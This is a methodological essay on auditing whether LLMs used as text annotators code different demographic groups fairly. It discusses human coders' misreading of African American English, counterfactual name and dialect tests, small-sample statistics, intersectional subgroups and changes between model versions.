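Agreement rates, kappas and regressions test whether the model agrees with human coders equally across groups, but not whether the human labels are equally accurate across groups. The human–human baseline doesn't test this either, because two coders can misread a text in the same way.

A model can be less accurate for one group than another even if the human labels are equally accurate for both and the model agrees with them equally often. Suppose that for a yes/no category, the human labels are correct for 90% of each group's texts, and the model matches 90% of the labels in each group. In one group, the model might differ from the coders only on the texts they got wrong, and so be right on every text. In the other, it might repeat all their mistakes and make as many new ones, and so be right on only 80%. We can infer that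 the model is about equally accurate for both groups only if the human labels are nearly perfect, or if the model repeats the coders' mistakes about equally often in each group.

### A dialect that the coders misread

African American English (AAE), also known as African American Vernacular English, is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he works regularly, not that he is working now. A coder who doesn't know the dialect can misread its grammar or mistake friendly teasing for an insult.

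In an invented example, speakers of AAE and speakers of Standard American English each write 100 messages, and 10 in each group are hostile. The human coders, who don't know AAE, label the Standard American English messages correctly but mark 15 friendly AAE messages as hostile. Model E makes the same 15 mistakes, while model F makes none.

| | Agreement with coders, Standard | Agreement with coders, AAE | Correct labels, Standard | Correct labels, AAE |
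|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Model F | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

Model E would pass any audit based on these coders' labels. Its kappa is 1 for both groups and its average signed error is zero, yet its labels make AAE speakers look two and a half times as hostile as they are. Model F codes both groups correctly but would fail the audit with a 15-point gap. Correcting Model F's estimates with a subsample hand-coded by these coders would make them worse, raising the estimated share of hostile AAE messages from the true 10% to about 25%.

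### Evidence about human coders

Human coders seem to make mistakes of this kind. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English (AAE) correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used data sets. Models trained on those data sets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of hand-labelled tweets. For all five sets, the classifiers tended to label AAE tweets abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

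These patterns don't prove that the coders misread anything, since the AAE tweets might have contained more offensive content. Sap et al. found better evidence in an experiment where coders who knew that a tweet was in AAE were significantly less likely to label it offensive. Some of the original labels therefore depended on how the coders understood the dialect. But telling coders about the dialect isn't a dependable remedy. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that it can also feed their implicit biases.

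In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), coders who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Replacing some coders could therefore change the human labels for Black writers' text while leaving those for White writers' text almost unchanged.

A model won't necessarily share the coders' biases. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 coders, along with the identity of the people each post attacked. They found widespread differences between groups of coders. When they told LLMs to answer as people with the same characteristics, the models' biases differed significantly from those of the people they imitated. An ordinary LLM annotator has no such persona, so its biases could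 differ from both. The method compares groups of coders without deciding which labels are right, so when two groups differ, it can't show which of them misread the posts.

### Swapping names and dialects

A counterfactual test changes only a cue to someone's identity and checks whether the model's label changes, so it can reveal bias without human labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports two such tests on 19 LLMs from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with more than 4 million judgements collected.

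In the first test, Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions and inserted first names associated with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people, using 20 women's and 20 men's names for each group. The two texts in each pair were identical except that one had a White name and the other had a minority name of the same gender. The models answered yes or no to 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable.

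The second test varied dialect. Törnberg wrote 15 self-introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages in Standard American English. He then made an African American Vernacular English version of each by applying up to nine grammatical features, such as "ain't" and double negatives. The models answered 14 of the same questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry.

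The next table compares results for four questions that appeared in both tests. Each figure is a difference in the share of "yes" answers, averaged across the 19 models, so −0.774 means "yes" was 77.4 percentage points less common. The brackets give the number of models with a difference in the same direction.

| Question | Dialect: African American minus Standard | Names: Black minus White |
|---|---|---|
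| Professional tone | −0.774 (19) | −0.009 (15) |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 (19) | −0.020 (15) |
| Hireable | −0.305 (19) | +0.031 (19) |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 (16) | −0.060 (18) |

The dialect effects are very large for the first two questions. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, judged the tone professional 94% of the time when the message was in Standard American English and never when it was in dialect. On average, the models also judged the dialect messages angry 15 percentage points more often and toxic 9 points more often.

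The name effects are much smaller. Models called people with Asian names intelligent about 4 points more often than people with White names, but confident about 4 points less often. They called people with Black names aggressive about 1 point more often. Of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group, 116 (4%) showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg puts more weight on how often the models lean in the same direction, which is reasonable for effects too small to detect in one model. But the models' results are not independent, because eight of the 19 models come from OpenAI and all of them were given the same introductions and names.

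Some of those names signal more than race. The Black women's names include Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person, and the Arab men's names include Rajesh, which is Indian. The introductions also contain no evidence about the traits in question, by design. Apart from the greeting and name, one reads, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." A model judging from this whether someone is a leader has little except the name to go on. The name might matter less in a longer text with real evidence.

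Hireability is the exception to the pattern of penalties. All 19 models favoured minority names over White ones, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 for Arab names, whereas studies of human employers have found that applicants with minority names get fewer callbacks. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found a similar reversal in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They changed the names, pronouns and other cues in 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, and eight older LLMs generally gave moderately higher ratings to the versions attributed to women and minority applicants.

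Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, the easiest kind to audit, and overcorrected. The experiments don't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an auditor who swapped only names would conclude that the models favour Black applicants, and would miss a 30-point penalty for the dialect that some of those applicants write.

### Whether a hand-coded sample would reveal the gaps

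Törnberg argues that the usual validation, which compares a model's labels with human labels on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal these effects. The study had no human coders, so it did not test this claim. Whether the claim is right depends on how large the effects are and whether human coders share them.

Suppose first that the human coders don't share the model's bias and judge tone without regard to dialect. In a sample of 200 texts of which 10 are in AAE, a 77-point drop in agreement on the AAE texts would lower overall agreement by only 4 points, but anyone who calculated agreement separately for those texts would notice the problem, even with so few.

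For the name effects, Törnberg's argument holds even with unbiased coders. If a model mislabels 10% of texts, an analyst would need about 1,700 hand-coded texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in signed error, and more than 400 to detect a 6-point difference. Few projects hand-code that many. A counterfactual test needs far fewer texts because it compares each text with another version of itself, which removes the other differences between the groups' texts.

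If the coders, like the model, find African American English unprofessional, the model will agree with them for both dialects. The choice of coders therefore matters more than the sample size, because a larger sample will only make the analyst more confident that nothing is wrong.

Törnberg's results also raise the question of what the right label is. The models labeled dialect speakers "educated" 69 points less often, but labeled them as having attended university only 6 points less often. They seem to have treated "educated speaker" mostly as a description of the language rather than of the person. If a codebook defines professional tone as the use of standard grammar, the lower rate for AAE follows from the definition, and both the coders and the model are applying it correctly. The unfairness would then be in the codebook, and comparing the model's labels with the coders' would not reveal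 it.

### Race and sex in police narratives

*Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins, Birks and Lloyd, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. It tested whether LLMs could identify signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in Boston police officers' reports of encounters with the public. Two people without experience in the field coded 500 reports using a codebook. They disagreed on between 10% and 24% of reports, depending on the category, and the researchers settled these disagreements.

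The three models were two sizes of Llama, each run with two kinds of prompt, and GPT-4o, run with one. Each model labelled every report ten times, and the majority label became the final label. When all ten of GPT-4o's labels for a vulnerability were "absent", the human label was the same at least 98.9% of the time.

For the counterfactual test, the researchers chose 100 reports that each described one identifiable person. They used GPT-4o to write 15 versions of each report, combining three descriptions of sex (female, male or unknown) with five of race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White or unknown). They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression for each combination of model, prompt and vulnerability to estimate how race and sex affected the chance of a positive or inconclusive label, adjusting for the original report.

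Few effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was 5.4 percentage points, for Asian people when the smallest model coded alcohol dependence. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to flag alcohol dependence when the person was Black, and 2.0 points more likely when the person was male. Relins and colleagues concluded that evidence of demographic bias was limited.

All these effects are differences from reports that gave no race or sex. In the larger Llama model's coding of homelessness, for instance, every named race had a rate between 2.1 and 3.4 points lower than "unknown". The named races therefore differed from one another by at most 1.4 points, which is more reassuring than the individual coefficients. But a small effect can matter when a category is uncommon. The 100 reports covered the four vulnerabilities about equally. If about a quarter showed signs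 of alcohol dependence, a drop of 2.8 points would mean missing roughly one such case in nine.

These results seem to conflict with Törnberg's mostly because the researchers changed different things. Explicit labels such as "Black male" had effects of a few points in the Boston police study, as did names in Törnberg's first test. The very large effects came from dialect, which the police study didn't vary. The tasks also differed, because a report that someone "has a drinking problem and is homeless" gives a model evidence to apply a codebook to, whereas with Törnberg's introductions the model had to guess.

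The police study also concerns the race of the people described in the texts, not of the writers or coders. If officers described the same behaviour differently depending on a person's race, changing "Black" to "White" would leave those differences in place. The test didn't examine the human labels, so it can't show whether race influenced the two coders.

### What counterfactual tests leave open

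A counterfactual test measures only the effect of the cue it changes. Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary hiring model that deletes names and pronouns before it rates applicants. Swapping names would not change its ratings, but it could still penalise a group through other cues. When the researchers removed names and pronouns from the real applications, LLMs could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender.

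Constructed texts may also not resemble real ones. Rule-based dialect is usually grammatical, but the text as a whole can still sound unnatural. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) used ten rules to convert text into AAE, and reports that three speakers of the dialect had judged each rule's output acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. *VALUE* (2022), which developed rules of this kind, points out that speakers choose which features to use, and that how many they use depends on the context. Törnberg applied the features systematically, so the test texts may contain more of them than most people would write, which could exaggerate the effect.

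Research on real tweets suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial texts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) translated 17,495 AAE tweets into Standard American English with an LLM, then translated them back. The back-translation helps separate the effect of dialect from translation errors. If a model gives the original and the back-translated tweet the same sentiment label, but labels the Standard American English version differently, dialect is the likely reason. Among tweets whose original and back-translation got the same label, and whose back-translation native speakers found natural, the Standard American English version got a different label in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model.

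The researchers argue that synthetic dialect understates real effects, the opposite of the concern about Törnberg's texts. Their figures count label changes in either direction, so they aren't directly comparable with Törnberg's. If dialect turned 10% of labels from positive to negative and another 10% from negative to positive, 20% of labels would change but the average would stay the same. The highest figures come from two models that often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet, so their labels were unstable even without a change of dialect.

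An older medical study, *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has the same limitation. Adding race and gender descriptions to synthetic clinical sentences about matters such as housing and employment changed 21.5% of ChatGPT's labels and 14.3% of those from a smaller model trained for the task. These rates measure how sensitive the models were to the added words, but not whether the changes put any group at a disadvantage.

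Finally, a counterfactual test doesn't show how often the cue occurs. The effect on a group's overall results is roughly the effect per text multiplied by the share of the group's texts that contain the cue. In a chat study, a 77-point effect would lower Black participants' rate by about 4 points if 5% of their messages had strong dialect features, and by about 39 points if half did. An analyst has to estimate that share from the real texts, and many short chat messages ("ok", "what about B?") probably contain no dialect features.

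The same method could test the second premise directly. Researchers could show each human coder one of the two versions of each text, chosen at random. If the human labels changed with the dialect as much as the model's did, agreement with those coders would be weak evidence about whether the model was biased.

### When an expert judges both blind

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, examined the human standard by treating people and models alike. Three trained coders and five LLMs used a 72-code codebook to code 2,560 messages teachers had sent to an AI assistant. A message could have several codes, so the researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number at least one assigned. If one coder assigns "grading" and "feedback" and another assigns "feedback" and "unit planning", the similarity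 is one third.

Average similarity was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, so by the usual standard, the models coded much worse than a second person would have. An education researcher who hadn't taken part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing their source. But in the 515 human–model comparisons where this expert preferred one set, they chose the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%).

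The results differed widely between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of cases, but GPT-4o in only 40%. The results also varied by code. The expert endorsed the code for English language skills 61% of the time when only a model had assigned it and 30% when only a person had, even though the human coders agreed with one another fairly well on that code. The reverse was true for "tiered scaffolding", or support adapted to pupils' levels, with 27% for models and 86% for people. The percentages for individual codes are rough, since the typical code had only about 18 such comparisons.

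The human coders had gone through three rounds of practice and discussion, which may explain part of the gap in agreement. Discussion can give coders shared habits that raise their agreement without making their labels more accurate. The study shows that an expert can judge a model's coding to be as good as the human coders' even when the two agree poorly. But it used only one expert, and another might have sided with the human coders, so it can't show that they were wrong.

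Liu and colleagues' results affect how to interpret an audit that compares groups of writers, although they didn't make that comparison themselves. If human coders under-apply a code that is more common in women's messages, a model that applies it properly will agree with them less often on those messages, as happens with model F. An auditor who finds a gap in agreement could therefore have an expert judge a random sample of the disagreements from each group, without knowing which label is the model's. This requires many judgements. With 515 split evenly between two groups, the 95% interval for the difference in how often the expert preferred the model would extend about 9 points either side.

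Blind review of disagreements can't find model E's errors, because the coders made the same errors and the expert sees only the messages on which the coders and the model disagree. To find shared errors, the expert also has to code some of the messages on which they agree. An expert who doesn't know the dialect will repeat the original mistake.

### When people and models hesitate over the same texts

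Nakamura and colleagues repeated 14 political science studies and found that models and people tend to disagree on the same ambiguous texts. They also question whether human labels should take precedence. When a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the codebook may allow both readings. Comparing the two labels doesn't show which is the case.

In a group audit, texts that allow two readings lower a group's agreement rate and make it uncertain how common a category is in that group. The researchers propose reporting a range instead of forcing each such text into a category. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as outside the category, and the upper end counts every one as inside it. Suppose 30 of 100 messages by women clearly elicit information and 10 are ambiguous, while 20 of 100 by men clearly do and 30 are ambiguous. The rate is between 30%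 and 40% for women and between 20% and 50% for men, so the data don't show which group elicits information more often.

The basic version of this method assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are correct, but a shared bias would make some of those labels wrong. People and models that have learned the same mistaken reading of a dialect will agree confidently, which makes the text look unambiguous. Similar patterns of disagreement therefore show that models and people find the same texts difficult, but not that either reads the remaining texts correctly.

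Coders who speak the dialect can help to distinguish texts that are clear from texts that the original coders and the model both misread. They could label a random sample of each group's texts, including those on which the original coders and the model agreed, without seeing the earlier labels. If the original coders' labels and the model's labels both differ from the new ones in the same direction on one group's texts, the second premise is probably false for that group.

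## How far a claim about a group can reach

Even if the human labels are equally valid for every group, an audit covers only certain people and texts, one codebook and one version of a model, so its conclusion is easy to state too broadly. The risk is greatest with small groups, where a few people represent everyone in their category.

### A shortfall in 176 messages

In the ETS Negotiation task, the model's kappa on Asian participants' messages was well below the human baseline (0.476 against 0.634, *p* = 0.020). Hao and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power, but low power can't explain a difference that the study detected. They may have meant that small samples give erratic estimates, which is a better reason for caution.

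A significant estimate from a small sample is probably too large. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.066, so an estimate had to be at least 0.13 from zero to be significant. If the true shortfall were 0.05, the study would have had about a 12% chance of detecting it, and the shortfalls it detected would have averaged about 0.16, three times the true value. The observed shortfall was 0.158. The data are also consistent with a true shortfall of that size, but it is not a safe basis for planning.

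The 176 messages came from roughly a dozen people, at about 15 messages each. Bootstrap intervals based on so few people tend to be too narrow, and this one (−0.272 to −0.012) barely excludes zero.

The human baseline may also be unusually high for Asian participants' negotiation messages. The two coders agreed much better on these than on any other group's messages, for which their kappas ranged from 0.405 to 0.488. If they had agreed only as well as they did on White participants' messages, the model would have fallen short of the baseline by 0.012. However, the model was also below the baseline for Asian participants in the other two tasks, by 0.073 and 0.011. Neither difference was significant, but the consistent direction is a reason to investigate further.

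### Twenty-four comparisons

The study makes 24 comparisons between human–model and human–human kappa, eight by gender and 16 by race. Three have *p*-values below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about one. These three are for White participants in Negotiation (*p* = 0.013), Asian participants in Negotiation (*p* = 0.020), and Asian participants in all tasks combined (*p* = 0.045).

Because the comparisons share messages, false positives tend to occur together. Most messages appear in four comparisons, by gender and by race, each within one task and across all tasks. The 0.045 result includes the same 176 negotiation messages as the 0.020 result, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

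With 24 tests, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.002, and none of the three results meets it. Even an analyst who had planned only the four racial comparisons in Negotiation would need a *p*-value below 0.0125.

But with a group this small, the shortfall for Asian participants would have to be about 0.20 to pass a corrected test. It therefore seems best to treat the result as a hypothesis and test it once, on new chats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of 0.08, half the observed size, the researchers would need about 950 messages from a little over 60 Asian participants.

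Multiple tests cause a different problem when a model has to pass in every group. If a model had a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 groups, and the results were independent, it would pass in all 13 only about half the time. Omar and colleagues therefore advise researchers to account for the number of tests before drawing conclusions about one group. In their test on chatbot safety ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx coders, and narrowly. The two failures are not independent, because both models were compared with the same 22 Latinx coders on the same conversations.

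A difference that is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests also does not show that a model treats groups equally. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether the error rate of the open model gpt-oss-120b depended on the coder's group, and found no significant differences after correcting for 21 tests. But the analysis included any group with at least 30 labels. With 30 labels and an error rate of 30%, the 95% interval extends about 16 percentage points either side.

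### People left out or merged

Hao and colleagues excluded 30 participants listed as "multiracial or not reported" from the race analysis because of small numbers. Yet they kept the 32 Asian participants, who wrote 674 messages compared with 484 from the excluded group. A stronger reason for the exclusion is that "multiracial or not reported" isn't a meaningful group. The researchers could still have published a separate agreement rate and interval for multiracial participants, without testing for a difference.

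Alipour and colleagues left out non-binary coders because there were too few to analyse, and acknowledge that this matters especially when labelling content that attacks gender minorities. Brown and colleagues kept more coders by merging them into men and "non-men", and into White and non-White. In one of their data sets, the 766 non-White coders come from a project that recruited in more than 80 countries, so their average doesn't describe any particular group.

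Omar and colleagues show that a small group doesn't always have to be dropped. They could test 16 multiracial coders separately because every coder had rated all 350 conversations. But their test resamples the conversations, not the coders, so a pass shows that the model can replace one of these 16 people and is much weaker evidence about multiracial people in general.

### Equal by gender and by race, but not for Black women

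Separate comparisons by gender and by race can both miss low agreement on messages by Black women. In this invented example, White writers wrote 80% of the messages:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White writers | 84% of 800 messages | 76% of 800 messages | 80% |
| Black writers | 64% of 200 messages | 96% of 200 messages | 80% |
| Black and White writers together | 80% | 80% | 80% |

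Even a regression with both gender and race as predictors would give two coefficients of zero, unless it included an interaction between them.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem and describes a classifier that looks fair on each attribute alone but is as unfair as possible to combinations such as Black women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives an example in which darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men both receive fewer positive decisions. When the four subgroups are equal in size, the differences cancel exactly only if the disadvantaged subgroups are paired this way. If one racial group is much larger, a small difference within it can balance a large one in the smaller group, as in the table.

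Differences between subgroups are unlikely to cancel exactly in practice, but averaging by gender or race alone may well dilute them. Suppose that agreement is 72% for Black women and 82% for everyone else, with the same numbers of messages. The gap is then two points by gender and five points by race, and an auditor could easily dismiss both.

Testing every combination isn't a complete solution. Two genders and four racial groups make eight subgroups, and splitting these by three tasks and three age bands makes 72. About 8,000 messages would give an average of 110 per subgroup, and far fewer in the smallest. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* points out that no imperfect model can be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because one could always define the cases it got wrong as a subgroup. Analysts therefore need to choose the subgroups that matter before they see the results.

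Little is known about subgroups of coders defined by both race and gender. When Alipour and colleagues combined the two, the results varied more, and no combination matched the models best in every data set. Omar and colleagues defined each of their 13 groups by a single attribute, so they have a group for women and one for Black coders but none for Black women.

### From a group to its members

An average for women or for Asian participants doesn't describe each member of the group. In the ETS gender regression, the LLM agrees with human coders on about 77% of the messages from a typical man in a typical team. The estimated differences between people and between teams imply that 95% of men have rates between about 61% and 88%. The average woman and the average man differ by only one percentage point. For a woman and a man picked at random from different teams, the LLM would be expected to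 agree more often on the man's messages about 46% of the time.

Alipour and colleagues similarly warn against the ecological fallacy, which means inferring something about individuals from the average of their group. They mention that a coder's past experience of harassment could affect how they judge offensive text. A finding that a model agrees less with Black coders doesn't show that it will disagree with a particular Black coder.

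### Other codebooks, languages and prompts

A model's coding accuracy depends heavily on the codebook. Recent models matched the human baseline on the political science tasks of Nakamura and colleagues, which were all yes/no decisions. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports a much worse result for descriptions of rituals. On six features, such as synchronous singing and dancing, the average kappa was 0.57 between people and 0.23 between models. People agreed almost perfectly about synchronous singing (0.92), but the models' average F1 score for it was only 0.57, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

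Neither study compares groups, but Hao and colleagues suggest that a less accurate model may also be less consistent across groups. The arithmetic is consistent with this. If a model agrees with people on 98% of all texts, its agreement rate can differ only slightly between two large groups, whereas the rates could differ much more if it agrees on 70%.

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, found that a result from one set of texts can fail to hold for another, even in the same language. The automated scores showed no bias by gender or native language on texts that human raters scored consistently, but biases appeared on texts where the raters agreed weakly, and an audit limited to the first set would have missed them.

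*Large Language Model Hacking* found that a single model's accuracy on the same task could vary widely between prompts. In the tests by Omar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna could replace a human coder on 53% of data sets when it took a majority vote over three prompts, but on only 29% when its prompt included a few examples. Their comparison of 13 groups used whichever kind of prompt worked best for each model, so a pass doesn't show that the model would also pass with a different prompt.

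Different models can also resemble different coders. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) measured how similar each coder's labels were to a model's, then what share of each demographic group was in the quarter of coders most similar to the model. On one of its data sets, which groups were closest depended on the model.

### New versions of a model

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how scores change when a developer releases a new version of a model. Twelve LLMs scored 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. The LLMs included five pairs of older and newer versions from the same developer. In all five pairs, the average score changed by more than chance could explain, with the largest change being 133 points. One model became unavailable during the study because its provider restricted access to older versions.

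The study didn't compare writers by gender or race. A model version that lowers every score by the same amount creates no gap between groups if it scores all the essays. But a gap can appear if the version changes partway through a testing season. If the new version scores 60% of one group's essays and 40% of another's, a 133-point change produces a false difference of about 27 points.

Sunkavalli recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of essays. A set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five changes. That set measures only the average, so an organisation concerned about gaps between groups would need a fixed set for each group, and each set would probably have to be much larger.

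Few audits by group cover recent models. The ETS study used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Törnberg tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Most studies of models released in 2026 don't compare groups, including Nakamura and colleagues' study of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Sunkavalli's study of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exception is the study by Omar and colleagues, which compares groups of coders on one set of chatbot conversations. Nobody seems to have repeated the ETS checks, which compare groups of writers, on a 2026 model.

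### From codes to scores

Hao and colleagues warn that group differences could appear when a test adds up each person's codes into a score, even if the individual codes show none. They say that fairness ultimately has to be judged on scores.

This can happen, for example, when the model's errors fall in different categories. Suppose everyone writes 15 messages, and each person's score is the number of their messages that acknowledge a teammate.

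| Per person | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages on which the model matches the human coder | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Acknowledgments, by the human coder's labels | 5 | 5 |
| Acknowledgments the model misses | 3 | 0 |
| Errors between the other categories | 0 | 3 |
| Score from the model's labels | 2 | 5 |

Agreement is 80% in both groups, but the model lowers every score in group 1 by three points and doesn't lower any in group 2. If the pass mark were 4, everyone in group 1 would fail.

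The signed-error test would catch this problem, but it can miss another. Suppose that in group 1 the model misses one acknowledgment per person and wrongly adds one, so every score is right. In group 2 it misses two for half the people and wrongly adds two for the other half, perhaps because it misreads some people's writing habits. The model agrees with the human coders 13 times out of 15 in both groups, and the average signed error is zero in both, yet every score in group 2 is wrong by two points.

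The direct check is to calculate each person's score twice, once from the human labels and once from the model's, and compare the differences across groups. Because scores have an order, the comparison of mean scores used in essay scoring can be used again here. That comparison is worth making even when the two sets of scores correlate well. In Sunkavalli's study, the models' correlations with human scores on the Brazilian essays were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart.

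### Wording the claim

A summary of the ETS study could easily read: "LLMs code communication fairly across gender and racial groups." This covers models, tasks and people that the researchers didn't test, and it treats agreement as fairness. A claim about gender that fits the evidence is longer:

On 8,281 chat messages from three ETS team tasks, GPT-4o (13 May 2024 version) matched an expert coder's labels about equally often for women and men. It used a five-category codebook. Agreement was an estimated 1 percentage point higher on women's messages, with a 90% interval from 1 point lower to 3 points higher. The interval is within a margin of 0.20 in log-odds, or 3 to 4 points, but the researchers did not set that margin in advance.

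The same data don't support that sentence for race, because the intervals for Black, Hispanic and Asian participants all extend beyond the margin. A claim about the smallest of the samples discussed here would be:

The model's agreement with the expert (kappa) was 0.158 lower than a second human coder's on 176 negotiation messages by about a dozen Asian participants (95% interval 0.012 to 0.272). This was one of 24 comparisons and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs testing on new chats.
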